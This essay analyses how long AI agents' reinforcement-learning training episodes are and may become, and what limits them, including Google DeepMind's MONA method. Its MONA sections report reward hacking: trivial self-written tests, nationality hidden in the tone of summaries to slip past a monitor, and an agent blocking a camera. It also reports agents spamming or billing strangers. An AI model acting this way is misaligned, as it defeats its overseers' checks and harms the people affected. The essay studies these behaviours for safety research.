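Agents may also get faster, which would delay these dates further. If their speed doubles every year while horizons double every 131 days, the run time of the longest tasks they can do doubles only every 204 days. One-week runs would then arrive in June 2029 instead of April 2028.

But agents might work more slowly on long tasks. METR's statement covers only tasks that agents completed, and most of the tasks in its set take a person less than a day. Wang and colleagues give an example in which twenty operations become eighty. If the same fourfold increase occurred on a project that takes a person a month, an agent that would otherwise work five times as fast as a person would work only 1.25 times as fast, and the project would take it five and a half days instead of 33 hours.

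Making attempts faster doesn't always produce good results sooner. In a 2024 comparison by METR, agents working on machine-learning problems could generate and test solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts. Yet the experts narrowly beat the best agents when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high when both had 32 hours in total. Today's agents are far better, but the episode length for a month-long task still depends on how quickly an agent reaches a good result.

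### Work that has to wait for the world

Speed helps only with the part of a task that the agent does itself. If the agent also has to wait for something outside its control, then

episode length ≈ human working time ÷ speed + waiting time.

Suppose a project takes a working month plus 21 days of waiting for an experiment. Doubling the agent's speed from five to ten times human speed shortens the episode by less than a day, from 22.4 days to 21.7.

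Many useful results require a wait that is hard to shorten. Cells need time to grow, and a clinical trial that measures patients' health at six months can't produce its result after one. Customers take weeks to decide on a purchase, and colleagues go on holiday. Long computations are a partial exception, because better engineering can shorten them. When Anthropic used agents to write a very large computer-checked proof in August 2026, the agents' software sped up checking by keeping theorem statements and proofs in separate files.

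Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives an idea of what agents do when they have to wait for responses. The researchers gave seven leading models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and stopped at least two of them for spamming or billing strangers. The agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails in total, but earned nothing from customers. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. While an agent sleeps, its step count barely rises but its reward delay keeps growing.

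In Bottleneck Labs' earlier test, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent spent 24 hours trying to expand an existing phone app and made 1,129 tool calls. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

None of these agents had any revenue from customers after 72 hours, so training on that revenue would have taught them nothing. A longer window might produce differences between them, but that isn't guaranteed. Running Unattended is a business that an AI operates with a $100 budget and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. According to its public log on the second day, another AI-run business still had no revenue after about 200 days.

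When feedback is slow, the reward delay can also be much longer than the agent's task horizon. A developer could train an agent to write advertisements, using three months of sales as the reward, before agents reach month-long horizons, because writing an advertisement takes a person only a day. The training might not be worth its cost, however. For work with quick feedback, such as programming, the task horizon limits how long an episode can usefully be, but agents work faster than people, so the episodes are much shorter than the human time suggests.

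### Published lengths of training episodes

The clearest public figures come from research on small models. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes training two open-weight models on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Each block of code counts as one turn. Episodes could last at most 40 turns for the 9-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Because the apps are simulated, the agent never has to wait for a person to answer.

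Limits in testing are similar. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* caps its evaluations at 10 turns for database queries, 50 for command-line tasks and 70 for a simple navigation game. The study's prompt also includes the number of turns left, in both training and testing. The model can use that number to work out when too few turns remain to benefit from work that only helps later.

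Turns can be converted roughly into clock time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which tests agents on engineering simulations, limits each run to 200 steps, 2 million tokens and two hours. An agent that used all its steps and all its time would average 36 seconds a step. The agent that waited for its colleague averaged about 13 seconds. At those rates, a 50-turn training episode lasts between 11 and 30 minutes. A nonstop week would contain roughly 17,000 to 45,000 steps, at least 300 times as many as the 50-turn episode.

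A training episode can run longer than a model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Chen and colleagues explain that the software around a model can carry a long task through a short window by summarizing the earlier steps. The length of the episode then depends on how the training program assigns credit. If actions taken before a summary get credit for the final result, the episode continues past the summary, and training also rewards the model for writing summaries that help it later. If the program scores each window separately, the episode ends with the window.

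### Long runs in use

Agents already work for days at a time on real projects, but a long run is a training episode only if a later update to the model depends on its result.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes one of the longest runs that a developer has documented in detail, the proof mentioned above. Over eleven days in August 2026, a team of Claude agents rewrote the theorem's proof in a form that the program Lean can check. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or around 6,300 a second, which is far more than a single agent could write. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that there were dozens of agents, and that a mathematician working on the same formalization has a five-year grant.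 The job would clearly take people much longer than any in METR's set, although the grant's length is not a measurement of that time.

The agents worked on it as many small tasks rather than one long task, using a platform described in DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform splits large theorems into pieces that agents can prove in parallel and tracks how the pieces depend on each other. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work.

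The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, each of which Lean could check separately. A developer training a model on this kind of work could reward it for each theorem, so a project requiring years of human time might yield episodes of minutes or hours. If the developer rewarded only the final theorem, the same work would be a single eleven-day episode.

The agents were also poor at estimating how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major part would take "1–3 weeks". They finished it that evening. Developers who label training tasks by expected duration could make the same mistake and get much shorter episodes than they planned.

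Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, also completed a task much longer than its measured horizon of 12 hours. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Completes Months of Scientific Coding in Days*, reports that it took days to write a program for modelling the early universe, work that typically takes researchers months or years. A 50% horizon doesn't rule out success on much longer tasks, and developers are more likely to publicize successes than failures.

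Some figures that sound like the length of a single run are totals across several agents or estimates of human working time. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays per researcher workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is 24.8 hours of run time per eight-hour day, summed across agents working in parallel. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a three-workday task in less than five hours.

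Other long runs consist of many short sessions. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts a coding agent five times a day to work on eight software projects, or about 750 sessions in five months. Holloran reviews the changes each session proposes. If a developer trained a model on the same work and scored each session by whether Holloran accepted its changes, the reward might arrive within a day. Scoring all 750 sessions by the final state of the software would make them a single five-month episode, provided that even the first session received credit for the result.

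### What the leading laboratories leave out

There seems to be no public figure for the length of the longest training episode of any current model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Even outside evaluators with special access can't always provide such missing information. METR lists important evidence that it could not discuss in its assessment of Anthropic's research, and quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

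The leading laboratories have stronger models and far more computing power than the researchers who train on 50-turn tasks, so their longest episodes probably last hours and may last days. Anthropic's statement about avoiding "ultra-long-horizon" tasks suggests that its episodes did not last weeks as of February 2026, unless it doesn't consider a week ultra-long.

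## What limits training on week-long and month-long episodes

Demand for month-long work would not lead directly to month-long training episodes. Longer episodes slow training because each update has to wait for the episodes' results. They also spread each reward over more text, which makes it harder to work out which actions contributed to it.

### Updates have to wait for episodes

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a batch of attempts has to finish before the training program can update the model, and only the updated model can start the next batch. Running more attempts in parallel doesn't shorten this sequence. Training therefore takes at least

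number of updates × episode length.

| Episode length | 25 updates | 1,000 updates | 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 day | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 1 day | 25 days | 2.7 years | 28 years |
| 1 week | 6 months | 19 years | 199 years |
| 30 days | 2 years | 82 years | 854 years |

The last column uses the number of steps it took to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as given in *LoRA Without Regret* by the AI company Thinking Machines. Each step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Nobody could train a model this way if every step had to wait for new week-long episodes.

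Useful training can take far fewer steps. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that language models often make strong gains in as few as ten steps. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to research questions on the web, and its test scores rose over the first 25 steps. At one round of episodes per step, 25 steps would take about half a year with week-long episodes. With month-long episodes they would take about two years, and the model would be badly out of date by the end.

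Developers can reduce the number of updates by making each one larger. Averaging over more attempts gives a more accurate direction for the update, which makes a larger step safer. This helps only up to a point, because the direction is reliable only for models similar to the one that made the attempts. Fewer updates also give the model fewer chances to build on what it has learned. If the model will try a good strategy only after it has mastered some simpler skill, making more attempts before the first update won't teach it that strategy.

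### Training on out-of-date episodes

Developers can also update the model while attempts are still running. In synchronous training, every update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch, which leaves many machines idle, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In asynchronous training, agents start attempts at staggered times, and the program updates the model whenever enough of them have finished. Even if each attempt lasts a week, some can finish every hour.

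The cost is that the program learns from attempts by older versions of the model. If it makes 64 updates a week, the first actions in a week-long episode come from a model that is 64 updates out of date. The minimum training time falls to about

number of updates × episode length ÷ lag,

where the lag is the number of updates made during an episode. With a lag of 64, a thousand updates take about 16 weeks with week-long episodes and 15 months with 30-day ones.

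*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a lag of 64 updates on mathematics problems and search tasks. Programs usually correct for lag by comparing how likely the current model and the older one are to write each token. If the current model is twice as likely to write it, the token counts double. This correction becomes erratic when the models differ a lot, so Hu and colleagues ignore tokens whose ratio is too far from 1.

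The method also corrects the estimate of how good each action was. The result of an old attempt depends on what the older model did after the action, and the current model might have done better from the same point. With both corrections, the method beat the best asynchronous alternative by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the gains persisted at a lag of 64. Most alternatives collapsed late in training on the search tasks.

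A lag that works on short tasks might not work on week-long ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that larger lags slow early learning even on mathematics problems. Developers can reduce the problem by sending new weights to an agent in the middle of an attempt, a technique that the research firm SemiAnalysis describes. However, the agent's first day of work still comes from an old model.

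Large lags may also force the program to make smaller updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied how many updates the program made before sending new weights to the agents. Doubling the interval from 8 updates to 16 halved the largest stable learning rate. If this inverse relationship held for week-long episodes, a program making 64 updates a week would have to make each about 1/64 of full size, and together they would change the model no more than one full-size update.

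The rule may be too pessimistic, because Song and colleagues used small models and a plain method without corrections like those in *COPC*. But it means that 16 weeks is an optimistic figure for a thousand updates' worth of learning from week-long episodes. The realistic figure is between 16 weeks and 19 years.

Reusing old episodes many times would reduce waiting even further. Game-playing systems have long done this, but according to the blog post on information and reinforcement learning, it works poorly for language models, which are unusually sensitive to out-of-date data. Asynchronous training can also favour hasty work, because quick attempts finish first and supply more of the early updates.

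### One bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about half a bit when p is 12%, the success rate that the fitted curve in the earlier example predicts for an agent with a 16-hour horizon on month-long tasks. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. An episode of ten million tokens, which an agent writing about 17 tokens a second would produce in a week, therefore teaches at most a thousandth as much per token as one of ten thousand.

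Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much a model learns per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, each token gives it up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens on a task at the edge of its ability in 2025, so reinforcement learning would give it less than a millionth of a bit per token. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who calls learning one bit a month "a slow way to make progress."

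Ord points out that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His best guess is that reinforcement learning still makes models very good at the tasks they train on, but broadens their abilities less than learning from text did. A model trained on month-long software projects might then improve little at month-long projects in other fields.

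The blog post, whose author at first agreed with Ord, replies that a reward contains few bits but all of them concern success at the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is unrelated to that success. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies far more bits per attempt than reinforcement learning but works less well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that the useful information in reinforcement learning is sparse but cleanly separated from the noise.

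Experiments at Thinking Machines support the idea that a few bits can be enough. Its researchers trained models on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. Adjusting a small add-on with three million parameters worked as well as adjusting the whole model.

The blog post acknowledges that this reply has a limit, because reinforcement learning depends on the model already being close to succeeding. A model that almost never finishes a month-long task learns almost nothing from trying, so it first has to learn the necessary skills in some other way.

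Developers can get more information from each episode. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a page of written feedback could in principle carry about 17,600 bits, though most of them would reflect the choice of wording. In distillation, a second model grades every token the first one writes, so the information grows with the length of the episode. *SRPO* (2026) reports that such methods match ordinary reinforcement learning with 10 to 100 times fewer updates.

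Ord also doubts that developers can afford to keep scaling up reinforcement learning for much longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power when a model is used typically takes 10,000 times more computing power in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

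Results since Ord wrote favour his critics. The longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks more than quadrupled between August 2025 and April 2026. Low information per token evidently didn't stop progress on long tasks, although developers may have made that progress without training on episodes that long.

The information limit is a limit on computing power, because a developer can save time by running more episodes at once. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have produced 53 trillion tokens if each had been ten million tokens long. That is about as much text as the leading models read in their initial training, and writing a token takes more computing power than reading one. The limit depends on how much an agent writes, so an agent that writes an advertisement and then waits three months for the sales figures uses few tokens per bit of information. But the wait makes each round of training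 very slow.

### Getting credit to early decisions

Suppose one decision on the first day of a project raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. With pass-or-fail rewards, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600 attempts, half with the decision and half without. A long project contains thousands of decisions, and the simplest training methods give them all the same credit. Developers have several ways to do better, but only some shorten the incentivized episode.

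Discounting future rewards shortens the horizon over which an agent can learn from them. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, the weights on all future rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the effective horizon is about 100 steps. The first action in a 3,300-step project would get essentially no credit for the final result. Extending the horizon to a nonstop week of 17,000 steps would require a factor of about 0.99994, which would bring back most of the noise that discounting was meant to remove.

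Learned value estimates work differently. The developer trains a second predictor, often called a critic, to estimate the final outcome from the situation at each step. If Vₜ is the estimate before step t and rₜ is any reward at that step, the step's credit is

rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ.

With no discounting and no reward until the end, the credit for each action is the change in the estimate. An action that raises the estimated chance of success from 40% to 55% immediately receives a credit of 0.15. Over the whole episode, these credits sum to the final reward minus the first estimate.

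If a critic's value estimates predict the final outcome, training keeps the long-range incentive. When gaining influence on day 1 helps on day 30, a good critic will reward it on day 1. The program can also update the model before the episode ends, which would shorten the wait between updates. But the critic has to learn from some episodes that ran to the end. Without them, its estimates of distant results are guesses, as in Carlsmith's second case, where short episodes can still teach long-range goals.

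According to the blog post, critics do poorly with language models, and *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that a related method doesn't yet work on problems that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Hu and colleagues used a critic successfully, but on tasks far shorter than a week.

Intermediate rewards can shorten the incentivized episode or make a long one easier to learn from, depending on which actions get credit. For example, a developer might reward an agent for each working component of a program. If each reward goes only to the actions since the previous component, the incentivized episode shrinks to the time between components. If early actions also get credit for later components and for the finished program, the episode stays as long as before and becomes easier to learn from.

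*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that rewarding each of n steps reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor proportional to n/ln n, which is about 400 for 3,300 steps. If the graders misjudge 20% of the steps, that factor falls to 36% of its original value. Chen and colleagues also describe methods that divide the final reward among segments of an attempt or concentrate it on selected steps. These methods change how credit is distributed within the episode but don't shorten it.

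Branching from saved states is another way to assign credit. For example, the developer can copy the agent's computer at the end of day five, run many different continuations to the end of the week, and compare the results. Each continuation takes two days instead of seven, and everything before the branch is identical, so differences in the results must come from what happened afterwards. The reward still depends on the result at the end of the week. However, testing a decision made on the first morning still takes the full week, and branching doesn't work for parts of a task that can't be copied, such as a customer or a cell culture.

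### Experiments with longer episodes

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained an agent to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by reading each paper, writing the code and running experiments. They considered it infeasible to train on full attempts, which can take more than 12 hours, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage of reinforcement learning, four in the second and six in the third. The average score on PaperBench, a test of this kind of work, rose from 55.9 to 57.3, then 58.7, then 62.6.

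The largest gain came with the longest episodes, but the later stages also built on the earlier training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of length. Before the reinforcement learning, training the agent to imitate a stronger model's attempts had raised its score by 17.3 points, compared with 6.7 for all the reinforcement learning. Imitation had also lengthened the agent's average test run from 1.5 hours to 8.9, longer than any episode in the reinforcement learning.

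Even when an attempt lasted six hours, the incentivized episode may have been shorter. The attempts were too long for the model's context window, so Liu and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces, and their formula gives each piece its own reward. If the judge scored the code as it stood at the end of each piece, early pieces got no credit for later results.

The gains carried over to other work but were small. The share of real software bugs that the agent fixed rose from 60.8% to 62.8%, and its success rate on a set of computer-security tasks rose from 5.0% to 7.7%.

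Tai and colleagues allowed up to 75 uses of tools such as search engines in each episode. Allowing all 75 from the start gave little early benefit over a limit of 25, and the scores later fell. When a weak agent goes wrong, it keeps going in the wrong direction, and the extra steps cost money but add little to what it can learn from the final reward. Starting with a lower limit and raising it as the agent improved worked better.

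Their training also tended to stall when the agent settled too early into a narrow set of habits. This does more damage in long episodes, where one early choice can determine everything that follows. They responded by returning to a version of the agent from before the stall and encouraging more varied behaviour. With week-long episodes, going back five training steps could lose more than a month of training.

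These experiments used fairly small models, and the leading developers probably train on longer episodes. Both projects suggest that developers will lengthen episodes in stages, so they are unlikely to jump from hours to months. Each stage adds to the total training time.

### What long training tasks cost to build

Long episodes require tasks that are worth a week of an agent's time and a reliable way to score the results. Having a professional complete a one-week task to confirm that it is possible would take 40 hours. Doing this for a thousand such tasks would take 20 working years.

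Liu and colleagues avoided most of this by using existing work. Their software collected published papers and wrote scoring criteria from each paper and its original code, which produced thousands of training examples. To save money, they also scored training attempts with an open-weight model instead of the commercial one that PaperBench normally uses. This approach suits fields with many finished, public projects, but it is much harder to apply to running a company or managing a team, where the records are private and there is no agreed way to score the result.

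Detailed scoring by people is expensive even for short tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a mathematics experiment in which rewarding each step worked much better than rewarding only the final answer, but required 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

Running the tasks also requires many computers. Liu and colleagues built a system that can run more than 10,000 isolated computers at once, with over 25,000 prepared software set-ups. R1-Zero was trained on batches of 512 attempts. If each attempt lasted a week, a batch of that size would occupy 512 such computers for a week, or about 86,000 machine-hours per update, in addition to the compute needed to run the model.

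### What more computing power changes

More computing power eases the information limit, because a developer can run more episodes in parallel and collect more bits in each round. It also makes credit assignment easier, because averaging over more attempts or branches reduces noise. Better models could lower the cost of building and scoring tasks, at least where they can judge the results reliably.

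Training rounds must run one after another, and extra machines reduce the number needed only by allowing somewhat larger updates. Faster machines shorten only the part of each round when the agent is working. If the task in each round is a working month of programming, done at five times human speed, 25 rounds take about five weeks, and doubling the speed would halve that. If each round also includes a 21-day wait for an experiment, the 25 rounds take about 18 months, and doubling the agent's speed saves less than three weeks.

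Training on month-long programming projects could therefore become routine well before training on results that take a month to arrive. Only training on such delayed results gives a model direct practice at carrying out plans over weeks.

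## Getting long work from models trained on short episodes

A developer may be able to get a month of work from a model without waiting a month to reward it. The model might be able to work for longer than its training episodes lasted, people or other agents might split the project into short pieces, or an overseer might reward each step without waiting for the result. If any of these works well enough, growth in task horizons is a poor predictor of when developers will start using month-long training episodes.

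### Running past the training length

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little incentive to work beyond the length limit used in training. An attempt earns reward only if it ends within that limit, so training favours stopping early. A model that continues anyway soon reaches situations unlike those in its training, and often becomes repetitive. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier remedies kept models improving up to about three or four times the training length, after which the models stalled.

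Wu and colleagues got much further by making the model work in rounds. In each round, it reasons about a maths problem, writes a summary of a paragraph or two and discards the reasoning. The next round continues from the summary, so each round resembles those in training, however many there are. They trained a small model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per problem. On one set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 40% with that limit to nearly 70% with 32 times as many tokens (512,000).

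*IterResearch* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that search the web. The agents were trained with at most 32 turns. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult searches, they answered 15.2% of the questions when allowed 32 turns and 42.5% when allowed up to 2,048. Their software keeps the amount of material given to the model each turn constant, so a late turn looks much like an early one.

If agents could exceed the length of their training episodes by this much on real projects, episodes of a few hours would prepare them for much longer work. At five times human speed, a working month of programming takes about 33 hours, or roughly four times an eight-hour episode. A full week of running time is 21 times the length of that episode. But each maths problem or search question has one answer, and extra time gives the model more chances to find it, whereas an agent on a month-long project has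 to build on its own earlier decisions.

### Chains of short problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this ability by linking school maths problems so that each answer became a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the length of a letter. Only the final answer earned a reward. The table shows how often a small model solved chains of different lengths:

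| Problems in the chain | Before training | After training on single problems | After training on chains of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

If errors on linked problems were independent, the untrained model would have solved 0.828² ≈ 69% of pairs, almost twice the share it actually solved. Dividing the actual share by the expected share gives a rough measure of how reliably the model carries a result from one problem to the next. This ratio was 0.51 before training. Training on single problems improved the model's accuracy on those problems but left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.49, while training on chains raised it to 0.79.

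Training on chains carried over to longer chains than the model had practised, but success on eight-problem chains was still only 2.2%. Training on five-problem chains from the start failed because too few attempts earned any reward, so Motwani and colleagues lengthened the chains in stages. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at full length, but only polynomially when the chains are lengthened in stages.

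He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in tasks where a model adds and removes items in a data structure. Training on sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, but training on single operations did little for sequences. They trained models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the longer problems than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which did well at the training lengths but dropped sharply beyond them. *R-Horizon* (2025) likewise attributes models' weakness on long problems to training on isolated ones, and combines problems to build its training data.

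A model therefore probably needs some practice on tasks whose steps depend on one another, but these tasks don't have to involve delayed rewards. A chain of five school maths problems has more dependent steps than a single problem, but a model can finish it quickly and get its reward at once. Developers can train models on long chains of reasoning or programming without delaying the reward by weeks.

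### Whether such a model stays short-sighted

The studies above measured accuracy, which doesn't show how far ahead a model's goals extend. That probably depends on what enables the model to work for longer.

In Wu and colleagues' method, the model never has to do worse in one round to do better in a later one. It gives the best answer it can from the current summary, so a long run can be a series of short efforts. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a model that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion may be better regarded as a succession of agents, each concerned with a very short period, than as one agent with a long plan. A model could therefore remain myopic as it generalizes from short episodes to long work.

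Suppose an agent trained on one-day episodes spends the first three days of a software project building tools that will save time in the fourth week. The agent is giving up progress now for a result much further away than any reward in its training, so myopic training has not made it disregard consequences beyond the length of an episode.

The agent might still care only about finishing the assigned project, and not about anything afterwards. Its training also never rewarded it for carrying out a month-long plan, so it would have had less practice at doing so covertly than a model trained on month-long episodes. But companies would pay most for models that generalize from short episodes to long projects, and this generalization could weaken the safeguard that short episodes provide before developers lengthen any of them.

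### Splitting a long project

In March 2026, Cotra suggested having agents divide up large projects. METR excludes trivially splittable work from its long tasks, but this is compatible with Cotra's suggestion because some projects can be split, though not trivially. A search through ten million words is trivial to split, since anyone can hand out the pages. In one of Cotra's examples, different people can build a shop's checkout and its inventory panel at the same time, but someone first has to decide how the parts fit together.

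Cotra thinks an eight-hour project is harder to divide than a month-long one. Someone writing a simple browser game, for example, makes many small decisions and discovers while working on the rules that they need to know how the graphics work. She tentatively offers a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture as an example of a task that really does take a year.

When Cotra wrote, agents had already finished projects that would each take a person weeks or months. She mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a conversion of a large game. She put agents' horizon on such extremely well-specified tasks above 100 hours, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours. The definition of the C language specifies much of what a compiler has to do, which makes the work easier to divide and check than most projects.

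Checking matters because errors accumulate across the pieces of a project. If a project has 20 pieces and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 12% of the time. If a check catches every error and the agent gets a second try at each failed piece with the same odds, it completes the project correctly 82% of the time. Real projects would probably do worse, since agents often fail a task the same way twice, and models failed Motwani and colleagues' pairs of problems far more often than multiplying the success rates for the individual problems predicts.

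Combining the steps of a task is a separate skill from performing each step. In their hardest test, He and colleagues used a task in which separate lines of computation have to merge. All their models were almost perfect at the individual operations. As the full task grew, models trained only on those operations fell to nearly zero on it, and even those trained on the full task got much worse.

Splitting a project among agents also leaves the manager with a long task. A worker agent can earn its reward within hours, when its piece passes a check. But it may not be clear whether the manager's first-day decisions were good until the parts are combined a month later. A developer who trains managers on that result is using month-long episodes, even if a manager makes only a few hundred decisions in each.

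People could manage the work instead, but that limits how much work agents can save them. If dividing a six-month project takes people two months, as Cotra guesses it might, agents could reduce the human work by at most two-thirds.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need to finish it. This is a better guide to episode length than one person's working time. If a team could finish one person's six-month project in two weeks, most of the work doesn't depend on earlier work, and a developer could reward it separately. The steps that must be done in order would take people at most two weeks, and an agent would finish them sooner.

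### Rewarding steps on sight

A developer could avoid long episodes even for managers if an overseer could recognize a good plan before anyone carries it out. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method based on this idea, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), in January 2025.

The agent takes one step, such as writing a plan or a piece of code. An overseer, either a person or another model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task and scores it. The training program adds this approval to any immediate reward. It then cuts the attempt into single steps and updates the model as if each step were a whole episode. Where ordinary reinforcement learning adds discounted future rewards to the immediate reward r₀, MONA adds only the approval, and maximizes the expected value of

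r₀ + a₀

Here a₀ is the overseer's approval of the current step. All the foresight comes from a₀, so the agent can learn a plan that lasts for weeks, but training cannot reinforce a plan if only its later results show that it is useful.

*MONA* proves that an agent trained with its method has an incentive to influence only the present situation, reward and approval, while an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. The MONA agent could still try to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. The method also can't prevent a harmful action that earns high reward in a single step, such as flattering a user.

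In principle, MONA can be as strong as ordinary training. If the approval perfectly reflects how well the best possible agent would do after each step, MONA produces the best possible behaviour. If it reflects how well a human expert would do, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert.

### The three tests of MONA

The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an agent could earn reward by a trick that takes several steps. Both methods received the same feedback, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also counted later rewards towards earlier steps.

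In the first setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 updates, ordinary training had taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

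The second setting used invented loan applications. The model summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. Correct decisions earned +1 and wrong ones −1. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted every correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted 70% of them. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used it could reach 1.

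MONA scored about 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit by hiding clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality almost never caught this. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still used tone.

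The third setting was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected the box going in. The agent could collect two rewards by blocking the camera first and then pushing in two boxes. In DeepMind's released data, the agent used this trick 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA, it never used the trick and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged these data for other researchers.

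In the loan test, training with MONA lost as much as 0.6 of a possible 1.0 in reward, but all of the lost reward came from breaking a rule. On other tasks, the lost reward could be real value. The researchers' example is a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose tricks developers could still detect and correct.

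The tests are also very short. The two with language models have two steps each, and a game lasts at most 50 steps. They show that removing delayed credit prevents a multi-step trick, but not that overseers could guide an agent through a month of useful work.

### When the overseer can't judge a step

The approval in the grid game came from a perfect solution that the researchers had already computed. Heath replaced that solution with two small models trained to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time.

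Heath thinks the agent had too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The 11.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much imperfect approval reduces performance. The absence of tricks is also weak evidence, because an agent that can rarely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence.

For month-long work, the difficulty is that some steps are hard to judge without their results. An overseer can see that a piece of code is careless, but may not know whether a research direction will lead anywhere. Training would then reinforce whatever sounds promising. *MONA* describes a compromise in which real rewards count for the next M steps and approval covers everything after that:

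r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴹr_M + approval of the next step

A developer could choose M so that a day's results count. Those results would reveal many mistakes, and the agent would still get no credit for results a month away. In the grid game, a larger M helped the agent complete the task, but once M was large enough, the agent used the trick again. The less accurate the approval, the larger M had to be before the agent performed well. Even with very noisy approval, the researchers could still find a value of M at which the agent performed well without the trick, but they knew what the trick was, and a developer who didn't would have to guess the value.

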